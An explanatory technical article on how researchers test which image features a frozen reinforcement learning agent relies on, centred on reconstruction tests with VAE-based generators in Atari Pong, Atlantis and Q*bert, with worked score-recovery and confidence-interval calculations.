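# Measuring what visual information matters to a reinforcement learning agent's decisions

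## Agents that act from images, and what it means to rely on a feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many agents act from images, such as the screen of a video game or the view from a camera on a robot or car. An image usually contains much more than the task requires, and training produces no record of which parts the agent has learned to use. To find out, researchers change the images a trained agent receives and measure how its actions and results change.

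### Pong as a task for an agent

In Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the game's own program moves the left-hand one. Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the documentation page for the standard research version, lists a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels and six possible actions. The actions are three paddle movements (up, down or none), each with or without the fire button. A side wins a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins the game (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*).

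At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, which is an image or a short stack of images, and chooses an *action*. In Pong, the *reward* is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise, which is nearly every step. One game is an *episode*, and its total reward, the *return*, lies between −21 and 21. The agent's *score* is the return averaged over several episodes. The *displayed* score is the digits at the top of the screen, which are part of the image.

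In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) quote scores of −20.7 for an agent that acts at random and 14.6 for a human player. Their own image-based agents averaged 16.4 in one version of the game and 20.9 in another. Scores can vary widely between games, so a single game is weak evidence of how well an agent plays. One policy that Lu and colleagues ran for 20 episodes had a mean score of −9.6 and a standard deviation of 12.6 points.

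The agent receives a reduced version of the screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) turned each frame to greyscale, shrank it, and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. They then stacked the last four frames into one observation, which holds 28,224 numbers, compared with 100,800 in one colour frame of the original screen. The agent needs several frames because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so two different situations can look the same. *Pixel to policy* (2023) reports that in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent was poor at sensing the ball's direction without stacked frames and improved with them.

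A *policy* is the rule by which the agent turns an observation into an action. In the agents of Mnih and colleagues, the policy uses a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the stack as input and outputs one number for each action, so six for Pong. Each number is the action's *Q-value*, an estimate of the future reward the agent will collect if it takes this action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, which is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. Training adjusts the network's weights until the Q-value of an action roughly equals r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Other network designs output a probability for each action instead.

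A change to the image can alter the network's output without altering the agent's action, and can alter the action without altering the score, so the effects on each are separate measurements. Suppose the Q-values are 0.80 for moving up and 0.75 for staying put, with the other four lower, and a blot on the image reduces the top two to 0.60 and 0.58. The output has changed, but moving up still has the highest value, so the agent still moves up. Even if the blot did change the action, the agent might not lose a point, because a wrong move while the ball is far away leaves time for a correction.

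After training, researchers can fix the agent's weights. The resulting *frozen policy* still turns observations into actions but no longer learns from rewards. Freezing is essential because if training continued with the left-hand paddle hidden, the agent might learn to play without it. Its recovered score would then show what a Pong agent can learn rather than what the original agent had been using. With the weights fixed, a difference in score between two sets of images comes from either the images or chance, and running more episodes reduces the effect of chance.

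### Present, required, relied on

Asking whether the ball "matters" to a Pong agent can mean asking whether the ball is in the image, whether an agent can play well without it, or whether this agent uses it.

A feature is *present* in an observation if some procedure, however elaborate, could compute it from the pixels. A single frame contains the ball's position but not its direction, which is present in a stack of four frames. Converting the Atari screen to greyscale removes the paddles' colours but keeps their brightness.

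A task *requires* a feature if no policy can score well without access to it, so a single policy that does score well without it shows that the feature is dispensable. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. With the opponent's paddle and all colours removed from the list, these agents still averaged 17.5 in Pong, so ordinary Pong requires neither. Showing that a task does require a feature is harder, because the claim covers every possible policy, including those nobody has trained.

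*Reliance* concerns one particular agent. An agent relies on a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else, changes its actions or its score.

The ball is the clearest case of something both present and required, though whether it is required depends on how the game is set up. Atari games are deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game. Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the general documentation for these games, points out that an agent could therefore reach top scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. One remedy is *sticky actions*. Each time the agent chooses an action, there is a 25 per cent chance that the game repeats the previous one instead. A memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game, so the agent has to respond to the picture.

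Pong displays the score, but knowing it does not help a player return the ball, and Delfosse and colleagues list the digits among the objects a designer can remove. An agent could still rely on them. The digits change after every point, so in a predictable game a network might have learned to treat a certain digit as the sign of a certain moment. Whether it has done so depends on the network and cannot be determined from the rules of Pong. If cropping the image to the playing area removes the digits, the agent cannot rely on them, because they are not in its observation.

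The opponent's paddle is present but dispensable, as the agents with the shortened list show. But the game's program moves that paddle to follow the ball, so its height is a good substitute for the ball's height, and an agent might track the paddle instead of the ball, as Delfosse and colleagues found with their own agents. An agent that wins at Pong must therefore have some information about where the ball is, but it may not get that information from the ball itself. Its play may also collapse when the opponent's paddle vanishes, even though Pong can be played without seeing that paddle.

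### Why watching the agent play does not settle the matter

It is hard to tell which features an agent relies on by watching ordinary play, because the candidate features move together. When the ball rises, the left-hand paddle rises with it, and so does the agent's paddle. A recording of this is equally consistent with an agent that follows the ball and one that follows the other paddle. Longer recordings would not help much, since they would contain more of the same movements.

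In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) built a test in which they knew in advance what information each agent would use. They encoded an expert agent's most probable move as a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by their behaviour.

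They also showed 31 students videos of two such agents playing Breakout. Of the students, 67.7 per cent thought the agent with the genuine hints mainly used the ball, compared with 41.9 per cent for the control agent. Nearly half (48.4 per cent) thought the agent with the genuine hints had the more robust strategy, while 35.5 per cent chose the control agent. With 31 respondents these percentages are rough, but they provide no evidence that watching the videos helped the students.

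Experts can also misjudge an agent by watching it play. Greydanus and colleagues first concluded that a strong Pong agent lured its opponent into the lower part of the screen and then aimed at the top. They dropped this interpretation after looking at saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each image region affects the agent's output at one time step. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a DQN agent with a similar winning shot, aimed at the upper or lower part of the field, where the built-in opponent cannot return it. A small change in how the opponent plays can completely disrupt a standard DQN agent's play. The agent appears skilled at Pong until conditions change, and only then can an observer see how much of its skill was specific to one opponent.

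### Two ways to change what the agent receives

Researchers therefore need an intervention that separates features that occur together in ordinary play. They have two families of tests for this. Both leave the game running as before and insert a step between the screen and the frozen policy.

In an *altered-observation test*, the researcher chooses a feature in advance and masks, removes, moves or recolours it in every frame before the frame reaches the policy. For example, the researcher might paint over the displayed score while the game still counts the points and the ball and paddles look the same. If the agent's actions stay the same over many games, that is good evidence that it does not rely on the digits. It can be hard to change only the chosen feature. A grey patch that hides the opponent's paddle also adds colours and edges of its own, as Greydanus and colleagues note.

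A *reconstruction test* doesn't require choosing a feature. A second neural network compresses and rebuilds the whole image, and the frozen policy plays from the rebuilt images. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) describes an experiment of this kind with Atari agents. If the score stays about the same, the compression has preserved enough of what the agent relied on. If the score falls, something was lost or changed, but the drop alone doesn't identify what.

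The network that compresses and rebuilds images is some form of *autoencoder*. Its encoder f turns the image x into a short list of numbers, the code z = f(x), and its decoder g turns the code back into an image x̂ = g(z), called the *reconstruction*. Training typically minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, summed over all pixels, as *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) sets out. The code is much shorter than the image (100 numbers, say, for 7,056 pixels), so the network cannot pass its input through unchanged. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) calls this narrow middle a bottleneck, which forces the network to find a compact description of the images.

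A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) encodes each image as a probability distribution over codes. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for every number in the code, and the decoder receives a code drawn at random from that distribution. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed reference, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the random draw and the second term, a VAE would be an ordinary autoencoder. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the second term is included because an ordinary autoencoder may place its codes in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a code from an empty region may not decode into a sensible image. The codes of a VAE cover the space more evenly, so a newly drawn code can be decoded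 into a plausible new image.

Neither objective contains anything about the game. Both add up errors pixel by pixel, and the Pong ball covers only a few of the 7,056 pixels, so leaving the ball out barely increases a network's training loss. A slightly wrong shade across the whole background can increase it more. Rupprecht and colleagues observed that a typical VAE produces blurry images that fail to capture small details such as the ball. A reconstruction can therefore have almost no training error and still lack the object the player most needs to see.

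## Playing from reconstructed images

Rupprecht and colleagues needed a generator that keeps such small objects because they wanted to find situations in which a trained agent behaves badly. Their generator, a modified VAE, is a network that turns a code into an image. By adjusting the code in small steps, they could search for a game screen that produces a chosen response in the agent, such as a high Q-value for one action. They tried this on Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. They searched for screens that gave each action a high Q-value. For every action, many of the resulting screens showed the oxygen running out, when only moving up makes sense. They then ran the agent through several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions with enemies.

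A search of this kind works only if the agent responds to generated images as it would to real ones. When Rupprecht and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly, without a generator, they got images that drove the agent's output up but looked nothing like the game. If a generator left out the ball, a fault in the image would look like a weakness in the agent. So they checked their generator by having the agent play from the generator's reconstructions. This is a reconstruction test, although they used it to assess the generator, not to find out what the agent relies on. They presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, but the scores below come from the 2019 version of the paper.

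### The agent and the generator

The agent was a double DQN, a version of the DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values. The researchers trained it for two million steps on greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels and then froze its weights. Next they saved 10,000 frames as it played, with one action in ten chosen at random on average. The generator therefore learned from the screens that this agent tends to reach, plus a few that it reached through random actions.

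The encoder has four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and each layer halves the image's height and width. A final layer outputs a mean and a spread for each of the 100 numbers in the code. The decoder runs the same steps in reverse and produces a 128 by 128 pixel image, which the researchers cropped to the central 84 by 84. They trained the generator in colour so that people could read its images more easily, and converted its output to greyscale for the agent. Training went through the 10,000 frames 2,000 times in batches of 16, for a total of 1.25 million weight updates, and took about four hours on one graphics card.

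### The three terms of the loss

For each image x, training minimises a sum of three terms:

L(x) = Lₚ(x) + η Lₐ(x) + λ KL(x), with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001.

The first term, Lₚ, is a reconstruction error in which some pixels count for more than others:

Lₚ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)², where wᵢ = |∂π/∂xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∂π/∂xⱼ|.

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and ∂π/∂xᵢ measures how strongly the policy's output responds to a small change in pixel i. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. If they were all equal, at 1/7,056 each, Lₚ would be the ordinary mean squared error. Because the weights increase with the agent's sensitivity, an error in a pixel that strongly affects the output adds more to Lₚ than the same error in the empty background.

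The researchers obtained the weights by guided backpropagation, which traces the network's output back to the input pixels and discards negative contributions on the way. The resulting weights form a saliency map. In Seaquest, most of the weight lay on the player's submarine and nearby enemies. The researchers acknowledge that such maps may explain a network's decisions poorly, but they use them only to focus the generator's training on certain regions, which requires only enough weight in roughly the right places.

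The second term, Lₐ, compares the agent's outputs:

Lₐ(x) = Σₖ (Aₖ(x) − Aₖ(x̂))².

For a DQN, Aₖ(x) is the Q-value of action k when the agent receives image x. To compute the term, the researchers run the frozen agent on both the original image and its reconstruction. The training signal then passes back through the agent's network to the generator, but changes only the generator's weights.

This condition is stricter than requiring the same action. The blot in the earlier example lowered the two highest Q-values by 0.20 and 0.17 without changing the agent's move, yet Lₐ would be 0.20² + 0.17², or about 0.07. Lₐ also penalizes an error that Lₚ can miss. The weights in Lₚ come from the original image, so a spurious second ball in an empty corner may fall on pixels with hardly any weight, but Lₐ still rises if that ball changes the Q-values.

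The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of an ordinary VAE. For a code with means μⱼ and spreads σⱼ it equals

KL(x) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²),

which is zero only if every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. It allows the researchers to start a search from a random code. A reconstruction test involves no such search, so the term does nothing to help the agent play. It does restrict how much detail the code can carry.

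### Playing with "generator goggles"

The researchers describe the agent in this test as wearing "generator goggles" because it chooses every action from a reconstructed frame, while the real ball and paddles still move by the normal rules.

The experiment compared four conditions in three games: the original images, a plain VAE, a generator trained with the weighted error Lₚ but without Lₐ, and a generator trained with the full loss. Each number is an average over 20 runs.

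| Images the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Weighted error only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, an average score of 14 is equivalent to winning each game 21 to 7. When the same agent played from the plain VAE's images, its average was equivalent to losing each game 21 to 13. With the weighted error, its average was equivalent to winning each game 21 to 17, and with the full loss it matched its original average.

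The Pong results are probably not due to chance, though the paper gives only averages and no measure of how much the runs varied. If they varied as much as those of Lu and colleagues' Pong policy, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, each average would be uncertain by about 2.8 points (12.6 divided by the square root of 20), and the difference between two averages by about 4. The steps from −8 to 4 and from 4 to 14 are 2.5 to 3 times that. The smaller steps in the other two games are harder to trust. In Atlantis, the agent scored one point more on the full model's reconstructions than on the original images, although the paper calls the original score an upper bound, and the simplest reading is that the two scores are the same.

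Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that their full model always improves on the plain VAE but does not always restore the agent's original performance. They reason that the agent would achieve its original score if the reconstructions were perfect, so the score can measure the quality of the generator. But an agent can also reach its original score on imperfect reconstructions, if the errors are in things it does not rely on or are too slight to affect its play. The Pong agent could therefore have scored 14 even if the reconstructions got the displayed score or the shade of the background wrong.

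The comparison also only partly isolates the effect of Lₐ. In Pong, the weighting accounts for 12 of the 22 recovered points and adding Lₐ accounts for the other 10, but the researchers did not train a generator with an unweighted error plus Lₐ. Such a generator might have done as well as the full one, which would make the saliency weights unnecessary, or it might have failed to draw the ball. Because Lₐ trains the generator on the agent's own outputs, a high score with the full loss also needs more careful interpretation than a high score with the plain VAE.

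### The arithmetic of the vanishing ball

Rupprecht and colleagues attribute the plain VAE's result in Pong to the size of the ball, which is so small that it contributes almost nothing to the total error. The ball covers about two of the image's 7,056 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ball is 0.6 brighter than the background, erasing it produces a squared error of 0.36 in each of two pixels, or about 0.0001 averaged over the image. A generator that draws the ball perfectly but makes every pixel too bright by 0.01, a difference few people would notice, has about the same mean squared error. A paddle covers roughly eight times as many pixels as the ball, so leaving one out adds about eight times as much error.

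By this measure, drawing the ball in the wrong place is worse than leaving it out. If the generator draws a full-strength ball next to the true position, with no overlap, four pixels are wrong instead of two, and the total error is 1.44, twice the error for no ball. So a network that cannot yet locate the ball precisely reduces its error by drawing nothing, or by spreading a faint smear over the places where the ball might be. The squared error is smallest when each pixel takes its average value over all the possibilities, which is one source of the blur in VAE images. For a small moving object, that average is very close to the background.

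The KL term also discourages drawing the ball. A VAE can convey something about an image only by moving its codes away from the reference distribution, which raises the divergence. Identifying one of N equally likely positions requires an average divergence of at least ln N. There are about 3,500 places for a two-pixel ball, and ln 3,500 is roughly 8.2. Multiplied by λ, that adds 0.0008 to the loss, whereas drawing the ball perfectly saves only 0.0001 in mean squared error. These approximate figures assume that the VAE's error is an average over pixels and that every position is equally likely, although the paddles give some clue to where the ball is. But the gap is wide enough that training could favour a picture with no ball even when the network can draw one.

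The saliency weights reverse this balance. If a tenth of the total weight falls on the ball's two pixels, erasing the ball adds 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 to Lₚ, which is about 350 times the unweighted figure and far more than the added divergence.

The plain VAE's code was probably long enough to hold the ball's position, since the generator that restored the agent's score in the table also used 100 numbers. Pong has very little to encode. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* that the positions and velocities of the ball and paddles, together with the current score, are enough to describe the game. The plain VAE lacked a loss that rewards using part of the code for the ball.

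The agent still got usable information from the VAE's images, since its average score of −8 is well above the −20.7 of an agent that acts at random. The ball may have survived in some frames, or the agent may have used the opponent's paddle, which is larger and follows the ball. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. They also do not prove that the missing ball caused the whole drop, because a blurry VAE image differs from the original in other ways too. A direct test would be to paint the real ball back onto the VAE's images and run the agent again, but the paper does not include one.

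### The same fault in another autoencoder

Tucker and colleagues encountered the vanishing ball while working on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from examples of expert play. To learn from only a few examples, they trained an autoencoder on game frames and gave its short code, instead of the full image, to the network that estimates rewards. Many standard autoencoders lost critical details such as the position of a ball or paddle, and often the object disappeared from the decoded image.

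Their remedy exploits the fact that simple video games use only a few colours. Their *pixel-class autoencoder* does not predict the brightness of each pixel directly. It sorts pixels into classes, each corresponding to a type of object, as follows:

1. Each class k has a typical brightness μₖ and a spread σₖ, which the autoencoder learns and which apply to the whole image.
2. For each pixel, the network outputs a probability for every class, such as 0.98 for background and 0.02 for ball.
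3. The brightness of the pixel then follows a mixture of normal distributions, one per class, weighted by these probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the network, the μₖ and the σₖ together to make the observed frames as probable as possible.

This changes how much missing the ball adds to the loss. The background's brightness is a single learned number, so once it is right, it is right for thousands of pixels. Most of the remaining loss comes from pixels that the network assigns to the wrong class. If the network gives the ball class a probability of only 0.001 at a ball pixel, the loss there is about 6.9 (the negative logarithm of 0.001), leaving aside a constant. Raising the probability to 0.5 reduces the loss to about 0.7, so two ball pixels can noticeably change the total. The network can also express uncertainty about the ball's position as a probability instead of a grey smear.

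On Pong frames, Tucker and colleagues found the moving ball much sharper in the pixel-class autoencoder's reconstructions than in a conventional autoencoder's, where in one example it had almost disappeared. The two had similar mean squared errors, which fits the arithmetic above, so a researcher who compared them by that error alone would not have known that the conventional one was losing the ball.

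The policy in Tucker and colleagues' system always received the original images, so their evidence concerns the quality of the decoded Pong frames, not how well an agent plays from them. They also compared the frames by eye. Their work is still an independent case of the same fault, in a different network with different training data. Their frames came from random play, while Rupprecht and colleagues used frames from a trained agent. Tucker and colleagues note that random play is unlikely to reach many of the important situations in a game, which may have made their reconstructions worse in those situations.

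The two remedies differ in what they preserve. Saliency weights emphasise whatever the agent's output is sensitive to, so a generator trained with them can reproduce the displayed score poorly if the agent ignores it. A pixel-class autoencoder needs no agent and preserves anything with a distinct colour, including digits that no player needs. Not needing an agent would be an advantage in a reconstruction test, because a good score could not come from fitting the images to the agent. But the method depends on flat, simple colours, which are rare in camera images of streets.

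### Atlantis and Q*bert

The plain VAE lowered the agent's score much less in Atlantis, from 108 to 95. The player defends a city by firing fixed guns at ships that cross the screen. The ships are larger than the Pong ball, so a VAE is more likely to reconstruct them. An agent can also hit ships by firing without looking, so the 95 means little without the score of an agent that cannot see the screen for comparison.

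Some objects in Atlantis are as easy to lose as the Pong ball. Google Research's *Simulated Policy Learning in Video Models* describes a network that predicts the next frames of Atari games, so that an agent can train inside the predicted game. The network most often failed on small but highly relevant objects, such as the bullets in Atlantis and Battlezone, which tended to disappear. A bullet that vanishes from a predicted game can no longer hit anything. With generator goggles, however, the real game still tracks the bullet and awards the points if it hits. The agent loses only the chance to react to the bullet, which may matter little once the agent has fired.

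In Q*bert, the agent reached 41 per cent of its original score with the plain VAE, 44 per cent with the weighted error and 48 per cent with the full loss. The losses that greatly helped the Pong agent therefore made little difference here, and Rupprecht and colleagues do not explain why. The paper also does not explain its units for this game. The scores probably count rewards of a fixed size, a common practice in training such agents, because a player normally earns 25 points for each cube and a raw score of 64 would mean fewer than three cubes.

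The game suggests some possible reasons. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes the colour of each cube it lands on, so the image has to show which of some twenty cubes have already changed, as well as where the player and the enemies are. With two colours per cube, there are about a million possible patterns, and 10,000 frames can include only a small fraction of them. Mistakes also do more harm than in Pong, because the player loses a life with a single hop over the edge of the pyramid. A reconstruction that only occasionally misleads the agent could therefore still halve its score.

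The generator may also have needed more training. The researchers used the same settings for every game, and they note in their supplement that longer training would give sharper images in some of the visually more complex ones. If so, the low scores in Q*bert reflect this generator more than any limit on what 100 numbers can encode. To narrow down the cause, one could show the frozen agent many pairs of original and reconstructed frames and count how often it chooses the same action for both. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the reconstructions are generally poor. If the agent nearly always chose the same action and still scored 31, a few serious errors would be the more likely cause.

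## Turning scores into a measure

A 22-point drop in Pong is more than half the range of possible scores, but a 13-point drop in Atlantis could be serious or trivial, depending on how many points an agent can earn without seeing the screen. Comparing the two drops requires a scale that starts at this blind score for each game.

*Score recovery* is the score on changed images as a fraction of the original score, with both measured from a *floor*, the score of an agent that cannot see:

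score recovery = (score on changed images − floor) / (original score − floor)

A recovery of 0 means the agent did no better than a blind one, and a recovery of 1 means it did as well as on the original images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar rescaling for comparing learning methods across Atari games, with a random agent at 0 and an average human at 1. Score recovery sets 1 to the agent's own score on the original images instead of a human's score.

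In Pong the floor is easy to set, because a blind agent loses nearly every point. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the standard software for these games, lists averages of −20.9 for random actions and −21 for an agent that repeats a single action. With −21 as the floor, the Pong scores from the reconstruction test become:

- plain VAE: (−8 + 21) / (14 + 21) = 13/35 = 0.37
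- weighted error only: (4 + 21) / 35 = 25/35 = 0.71
- full loss: (14 + 21) / 35 = 1

### How well can an agent play blind?

In Atlantis, the choice of floor changes the conclusion. With a floor of zero, the plain VAE's recovery is 95/108 = 0.88, which suggests that the agent lost little. But if the floor were a blind agent's score of, hypothetically, 80 points, recovery would be (95 − 80)/(108 − 80) = 15/28 = 0.54, and the agent would have lost nearly half of what it gained by seeing.

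Published scores for blind play in Atlantis vary too much to establish a floor. A random agent averaged 33,058 points in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, but *Atari-5* (2022) lists 12,850 for random play and 29,028 for an average human. Differences in set-up, such as the time limit and how often the agent chooses a new action, probably explain much of the gap. Neither random score is on the scale of Rupprecht and colleagues' table, where the original agent scored 108. Both suggest that firing blindly earns a substantial score, so a floor of zero makes the VAE look better than it was.

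For Q\*bert, we can roughly estimate the floor set by random play. Random play earned 169 points in the 2012 paper, more than twice the 64 that Rupprecht and colleagues list for their trained agent, which supports the idea that their table counts rewards instead of points. Each reward in Q\*bert is worth at least 25 points, so 169 points come from at most seven rewards. With a floor of 7, the plain VAE's recovery is 19/57 = 0.33 and the full model's is 24/57 = 0.42. With a floor of zero, they are 0.41 and 0.48.

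Agents that ignore the screen can also get different scores, depending on how they choose actions. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, random actions earned 0 points in the 2012 tests, while an agent that repeated one action earned 21. The best of five learning agents earned 19.1. A researcher who used the random agent as the floor would have attributed all 19.1 points to the learning agent's use of the screen, even though an agent could earn more by holding the joystick in one position.

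In a fully deterministic game, even the best repeated action may be too low a floor, because a blind agent can follow a memorised sequence. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions. It averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, compared with 673 for a DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 148, while the DQN's was 687. Without sticky actions, the floor in such a game could exceed the original score, and score recovery would be meaningless.

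Another option is to run the frozen policy on frames recorded from a different episode of the same game, such as Pong or Atlantis. Those frames look normal to the agent but contain no information about the game in progress. The resulting score would show how well this agent plays when it can't see the current game, which is the closest match to what a reconstruction test measures. Whichever floor researchers choose, they need to measure it with the same agent settings, time limit and scoring units as the other scores.

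### What an average of 20 games can support

Every score in the formula is an average over a limited number of games, so score recovery also has a margin of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual calculation. If n scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√n, and a 95 per cent confidence interval is m ± t·s/√n, where t is about 2.09 for 20 scores. If the standard deviation were 12.6, the figure taken earlier from Lu and colleagues' policy, each Pong average in the reconstruction test would have a margin of ±5.9 points.

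On that assumption, the intervals for the weighted error (−2 to 10) and the full loss (8 to 20) overlap slightly. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, overlapping intervals don't show whether two scores differ, and the proper check is an interval for the difference, which here would be the observed gap ±8 points. The gain from −8 to 4 could then be between 4 and 20 points, and the gain from 4 to 14 between 2 and 18, so both gains are probably real but their sizes are uncertain. The plain VAE's recovery of 0.37 could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.55. The full model's recovery of 1 could lie between about 0.8 and 1.2, so equal averages of 14 don't show that the agent lost nothing.

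No comparable standard deviation is available for the other two games, so the last column below shows how small it would have to be for each gap between averages to be statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. With 20 games per condition, the gap must exceed about 0.64 times the standard deviation of single-game scores.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap is clear only if the standard deviation is below |
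|---|---|---|
| Pong, plain VAE and weighted error | 12 | 19 |
| Pong, weighted error and full loss | 10 | 16 |
| Atlantis, plain VAE and original | 13 | 20 |
| Atlantis, plain VAE and weighted error | 3 | 4.7 |
| Atlantis, full loss and original | 1 | 1.6 |
| Q\*bert, full loss and original | 33 | 52 |
| Q\*bert, plain VAE and full loss | 5 | 7.8 |
| Q\*bert, plain VAE and weighted error | 2 | 3.1 |

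The large drop in Q\*bert would be distinguishable from chance even if scores varied widely from game to game. The one-point gap in Atlantis would be distinguishable only if games varied by less than 2 per cent of the score, and the two- and three-point gaps are also too small to interpret without the individual scores. Four conditions in three games allow 18 pairwise comparisons, so checking them all at the 95 per cent level should produce about one false difference by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends stricter thresholds when making many comparisons.

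The formula with t assumes that scores roughly follow a normal distribution, but they often don't. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, and about two thirds of the score distributions failed a test of normality. In one task, about 30 per cent of the runs failed completely, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include them. The researchers therefore recommend measuring spread by the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead of the standard deviation. They also warn against using a confidence interval to measure spread, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if the scores vary widely.

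A common alternative to the normal formula is the *bootstrap*. The researcher draws 20 scores at random from the 20 observed ones, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. After about 10,000 repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95 per cent of these means. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the bootstrap as the default, but it cannot make up for events that are missing from the sample. They describe a task in which about 5 per cent of DQN training runs failed disastrously. A sample of ten runs had a 60 per cent chance of including no such failure, in which case the interval was too optimistic. If a fault in Q\*bert were similarly rare, a sample of 20 games would have a 36 per cent chance of not including it.

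Patterson and colleagues also distinguish between an agent, meaning one trained network, and the algorithm that produces such agents. Results from twenty games with one frozen policy apply only to that policy and its generator. A claim about double DQN agents in general requires several separately trained agents, each with its own generator. Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing median scores on a set of 26 Atari games required 50 to 100 training runs, more than the 20 or 30 often considered enough. Training takes a lot of computation, but playing another game with a frozen policy takes only minutes. At the standard deviation assumed above, about 300 games per condition would narrow the margin on a difference in Pong scores to ±2 points.

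### Comparing single decisions

A game yields one score but thousands of decisions, so researchers can also compare the agent's output frame by frame. *Action agreement* is the share of frames on which the policy chooses the same action for the original and the changed image. The change in Q-values is a finer measure, and Rupprecht and colleagues penalise it with their loss term Lₐ. Both measures need far fewer games than comparing scores does, and they show when the agent's decisions change.

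Neither accounts for how much a decision matters. Suppose a game of Pong takes 2,000 decisions, and five wrong ones in a row just before the ball arrives are enough to miss it. The agent could then lose 21 to 0 by making 105 wrong decisions, while still agreeing with its original choices about 95 per cent of the time.

Agreement can also be low without any loss in performance. In Pong, for example, the fire button has no effect while the ball is in play, so switching between "up" and "up with fire" lowers the agreement score but moves the paddle the same way. A sensible agreement measure for Pong would therefore merge such duplicate actions before comparing choices.

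Choosing which frames to test is also difficult. Researchers usually have a recording of the agent's normal play and can easily reconstruct those frames and count disagreements. But an agent that plays from reconstructions soon reaches situations that the recording doesn't contain.

### How errors compound

The theory of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, deals with this difficulty. In a reconstruction test, the frozen policy acts as the expert when given the original images and as the imitator when given reconstructions. The mathematics applies even if the expert plays badly.

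*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the central bound. Suppose an episode has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in situations the expert would meet. The imitator's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. If mistakes had no later consequences, the excess would be at most Tε.

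*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes a short argument for the extra factor of T. Suppose an imitator never recovers from its first mistake and loses that step and every later one. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and then loses T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss grows roughly as T²ε/2 while Tε is small. With one wrong action in 10,000 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the imitator makes a mistake in only about a tenth of episodes but loses 48 steps averaged over all episodes. Doubling the episode to 2,000 steps raises the average loss to 187, nearly four times as much.

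Reconstructions could cause such a spiral. A generator learns from the screens the agent usually reaches. After a mistake, the agent may reach a screen that was rare in the generator's training data, receive a poorer image and make another mistake. Rupprecht and colleagues collected some of their training frames using random actions, which reduces this risk slightly because those frames include some of the situations that follow a wrong move.

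The quadratic loss is a worst case, and how close a game comes to it depends on whether the player can recover from a wrong action. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, uTε, where ε is the imitator's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In Pong, a wrong action can turn a won rally into a lost one, a difference of two points, and then play restarts with a new serve. In Q\*bert, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes, one wrong action can send the player off the pyramid and lose a life. The same error rate can therefore do much more damage in Q\*bert, which may partly explain why the full model restored the agent's score in Pong but not in Q\*bert.

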